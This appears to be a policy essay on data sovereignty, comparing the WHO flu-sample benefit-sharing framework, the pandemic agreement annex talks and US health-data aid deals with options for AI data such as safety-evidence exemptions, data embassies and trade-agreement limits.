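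WHO's members unanimously adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. Makers of flu vaccines, drugs and tests that use WHO's laboratory network pay a yearly cash contribution towards preparing for and responding to pandemics, according to WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*. Manufacturers also sign contracts promising WHO some of their products in the next flu pandemic.

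WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* lists what the PIP Framework has produced: $350 million in contributions, support for 86 countries, more than 100 contracts, about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production and 250,000 diagnostic kits. The money comes to at most about $4 million per country over 15 years. The vaccine share is worth more, but developing countries have over 80% of the world's people, and nobody will know whether manufacturers will deliver the promised doses until another flu pandemic.

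After more than four years, Indonesia won a claim on future vaccines that it shares with other developing countries, but no payment for its own samples and no control over the patents. Peter Horby, an infectious disease researcher interviewed alongside Peiris, thinks Indonesia's refusal did good because it forced people to think about sharing the benefits of research fairly. Peiris says the framework has not fully solved the problem and covers only flu. *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos* calls the framework the world's only functioning system of its kind for public health.

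The flu bargain was possible because the virus changes constantly, so manufacturers need new samples every year, and almost all the samples come through one network with one set of terms. AI developers get data from thousands of sources and can usually skip a country that asks too much. A single government could therefore expect less than WHO's members won jointly, which is a reason to negotiate as a region. But AI developers can more easily be generous than vaccine makers, because a developer can let clinics use a model and still sell it to everyone else, whereas a manufacturer cannot sell a dose promised to WHO during a shortage.

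### The pandemic agreement

Countries are now trying to extend the flu bargain to other diseases, and to genetic sequences as well as physical samples. A laboratory can design a vaccine from a sequence without having a sample of the virus, so this is already a dispute about data. In May 2025 WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement but postponed its hardest part, an annex on access to pathogens and sharing of benefits. According to WHO, they cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished.

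Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and gave themselves another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two rival proposals from July. Under the African countries' "federated" model, the country where a pathogen was found would keep control of the samples and raw data. Users would accept binding obligations at the start and get access through a network of national and regional institutions. The European Union's "hybrid" model would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with several routes to access. Both would give each sample a permanent identifier, so that anyone could trace how others had used the sample and its sequences.

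The two sides disagree most about when a user should have to promise to share benefits. In December 2025 more than 80 countries proposed standard contracts that would tie access to benefits from the outset. The EU and other rich countries replied that such contracts could slow early research, burden small companies and lead companies and scientists to avoid the system. Avoidance is a serious risk for data, because if a sequence is also in an open database, a company can take it from there and owe nothing.

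Pakistan answered this at the talks in November, arguing that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it, according to *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026). It said countries would share faster if they could see what they got in return. A drug company might accept a contract to avoid lawsuits and get new samples quickly, much as some AI developers pay publishers for text they could have copied from the web.

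Nearly all the regional groups that spoke in September called for binding contracts (Cullinan, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, 2026). But that month negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover and whether to leave out flu, according to *WHO* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an account from the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. On 13 November, members reaffirmed that they would finish the annex in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

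### Health data in American aid agreements

While those talks continue, the United States has been negotiating with African governments one at a time. ABC News' *Zambia will sign $3.6 billion health plan with US* (2026), an Associated Press report, sets out the usual terms. At least nine African countries have promised to send health data and specimens within five days of a request. The agreements allow the United States to pass these to up to ten unnamed American organisations outside government to develop tests and treatments. The supplying country would have to pay for those treatments, and would get them only if money was available and American needs had been met first.

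These terms are almost the reverse of the flu framework, in which companies make promises in exchange for viruses. Zimbabwe's spokesperson, Nick Mangwana, said the country refused because "our nation would provide the raw materials for scientific discovery" with no assurance of getting the products. He also complained that the United States offered no data in return.

Ghana objected that the request was too broad. The agreement would have run for five years but covered 25 years of health records, according to *World Insights* (You, Gao and Xu, 2026), an article for Xinhua, China's state news agency. Xinhua has a motive to report complaints about American aid, but it quotes the head of Ghana's Data Protection Commission, Arnold Kavaarpuo, by name. He said the Americans also wanted dashboards, reporting tools and data models, and that ten US entities could have used them without Ghana's prior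 approval. He called this outsourcing the country's health data system. President John Mahama said his cabinet had "thrown out" the proposal "in record time".

The refusals had different results. Zambia kept its data and its aid. The United States ended all health aid to Zimbabwe in September 2026, and that month it also announced that it would phase out its funding of HIV treatment in Namibia. According to local media, Namibia had rejected some of the clauses, but neither government publicly linked this to the phase-out. Uganda agreed to share its data but will still get less than the United States used to give, with the amount falling each year, as Lerner and Barry-Jester (2026) report in *Digital Colonialism*.

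Kenya's High Court struck down the country's health deal in December, finding that the government had made the agreement without the public participation the constitution requires and that the data-sharing agreement was also unconstitutional, according to ABC News' *A Kenyan court nullifies a $2.5bn 'America First' health deal* (2026). The court refused the government's request to suspend the ruling for 30 days. *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026), a notice from the Kenyan health-rights group KELIN, confirms that the judgment covers both the health and data agreements. The lesson for any government that wants to attach terms to data exports is that it needs its own citizens' consent as well as the buyer's.

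No African government seems to have won a guaranteed share of the treatments, as Indonesia sought to do through its refusal. Indonesia was withholding something that drug companies could not get elsewhere, and many developing countries supported it. The African governments were negotiating separately with a donor that paid for their patients' medicines.

### Letting safety evidence through

The bird flu case also suggests a way to keep data rules from blocking AI safety work. Fidler distinguishes between sharing viruses to assess a risk and sharing them to develop products. He describes two readings of WHO's health regulations, revised in 2005. On one, countries must share samples for surveillance but can still demand benefits when companies use the samples to make vaccines. On the other, countries must share only "public health information", which does not include physical samples. Under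 either reading, the distinction is useful for AI, because a country could charge developers for training on its records and still send evidence of dangerous failures abroad for free.

No localisation law seems to contain an exemption written for AI safety. The nearest models are exemptions and information-sharing rules for other public purposes. The GDPR allows personal data to be sent abroad without the usual safeguards when necessary for important reasons of public interest. Its preamble gives exchanges between financial supervisors and the tracing of contagious diseases as examples. In aviation, a country where an airliner crashes must notify the countries that designed and built it, which can send experts to join the investigation.

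Suppose India had such an exemption, and the Mumbai bank's AI agent had refunded 50 wrong customers. The bank could send the logs of those 50 cases to the model's developer and to an approved evaluator in London, after removing anything irrelevant to the fault. It would notify the central bank the same day rather than wait for approval. The recipients could use the logs only to investigate, and would have to send their findings to India and delete the logs after, say, 90 days. A report without any customer's data would not require notification.

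To find out how often the agent fails, an evaluator would need to see cases in which it worked, possibly thousands of them, as well as the incidents. She could study the successful cases at the bank or have the bank run her program on its own servers, so the exemption could be limited to incidents. Speed matters most after an incident, because other banks may be using the same model. China's security assessment can take 45 days, which would be far too slow.

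Governments have good reason to fear that developers would abuse the exemption by passing off ordinary data collection as safety research. The American health agreements show how this could happen. Their stated purpose for sharing data is to track diseases that could cause epidemics, but the same clauses let unnamed organisations use the data to develop products. An exemption for AI would therefore have to ban training on the records and name who may receive them. A public register of transfers would let outsiders check whether companies were using the exemption too often.

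### Data embassies

A data embassy is a set of servers in one country that remain under another country's law. Estonia opened the first one, in Luxembourg. Many Estonian registers exist only in digital form, so an invasion or a large cyberattack could leave the state unable to prove who owned a house or was entitled to a pension. Cyberattacks had already disrupted Estonian government websites in 2007. The two governments signed an agreement in 2017, and their parliaments ratified it in 2018. The servers hold copies of ten databases, including the population, land, business and pension registers.

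Estonia considered putting the servers in its ordinary embassies but decided that the buildings lacked secure construction, reliable connections and technical staff. The treaties that protect embassies do not clearly cover a rented room in a data centre, so Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg uses their wording to give the servers similar protection. Bahrain went further in 2018 and passed a general law that allows data stored there by foreign customers to be subject to the law of the customers' home country.

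For a government that worries about war or flooding, storing copies abroad in a data embassy is safer than strict localisation, which would put every copy in the same danger. Ukraine had to change its data rules quickly after Russia's invasion in 2022. The World Bank suggests that for small island states and countries in conflict, digital sovereignty may mainly mean keeping services running. A data embassy suits that aim, though it creates few jobs or skills at home.

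A country with little electricity could also use a data embassy to place chips in a country with plenty and train AI models there on its own records, under its own law. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let foreign governments set up AI data centres there on this basis. If several countries kept test records in the same host country, an evaluator could examine them all in one visit.

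However, the host's promise binds only the host. If an American cloud company ran the servers, US courts could still order it to produce the data, and the US government could still block the sale of replacement chips. The host could also break its promise, so a country has to choose a host it expects to remain friendly.

### What trade agreements allow

No worldwide rule forbids data localisation, and the countries negotiating on digital trade at the WTO left data flows out of the text they published in 2024. The limits come from regional and bilateral agreements, which differ greatly. The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement whose members include Japan, Viet Nam and the United Kingdom, bars governments from making local servers a condition of doing business. Governments may still require them for a legitimate public aim if the rule is not disguised protectionism and goes no further than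 necessary. The ban does not cover government-held records and largely excludes banks.

A health ministry in a CPTPP country can therefore keep its own records at home. A rule making every foreign app use local servers would be harder to defend, especially if ministers had said it would help domestic cloud companies. A government would thus be unwise to argue openly that keeping data at home, like keeping ore, brings the industry with it.

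The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada is stricter because its clause on local servers has no such exception, so governments have to rely on narrower general ones. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, which includes China, Indonesia and most of South-East Asia, is much looser. Each government decides for itself whether a localisation rule is necessary, and the others cannot challenge the rule before the agreement's dispute panels. Indonesia would have much less freedom to impose such rules on American companies if its 2026 agreement with the United States took effect.

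None of these agreements prevents a country from requiring a local copy of data, provided that firms can process the data anywhere and do not have to set up their own servers to hold the copy. Conditional transfer is also widely accepted, although a condition that nobody can meet could count as a disguised ban. Regional pools are the least likely to conflict with the agreements, as long as members join by choice and do not exclude companies from countries to which they have promised equal treatment.

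Trade rules could be a bigger obstacle to safety testing and payment in kind. The North American agreement stops governments from demanding a program's source code or algorithms as a condition of selling it, but lets regulators obtain them for a specific investigation. Regulators could use this exception after an AI system had caused harm. It is less clear whether they could demand a model's parameters for routine testing before release, because the agreement predates today's AI models and does not mention parameters.

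A government can reduce these risks by putting its terms in a licence for a particular dataset instead of a law that applies to every foreign company. If a health ministry offers to let a developer train on its scans in exchange for free use of the model and the right to test it, the developer can refuse and still do business in the country. If a law demanded the same from every AI company entering the market, a trading partner could reasonably call it a forced transfer of technology.
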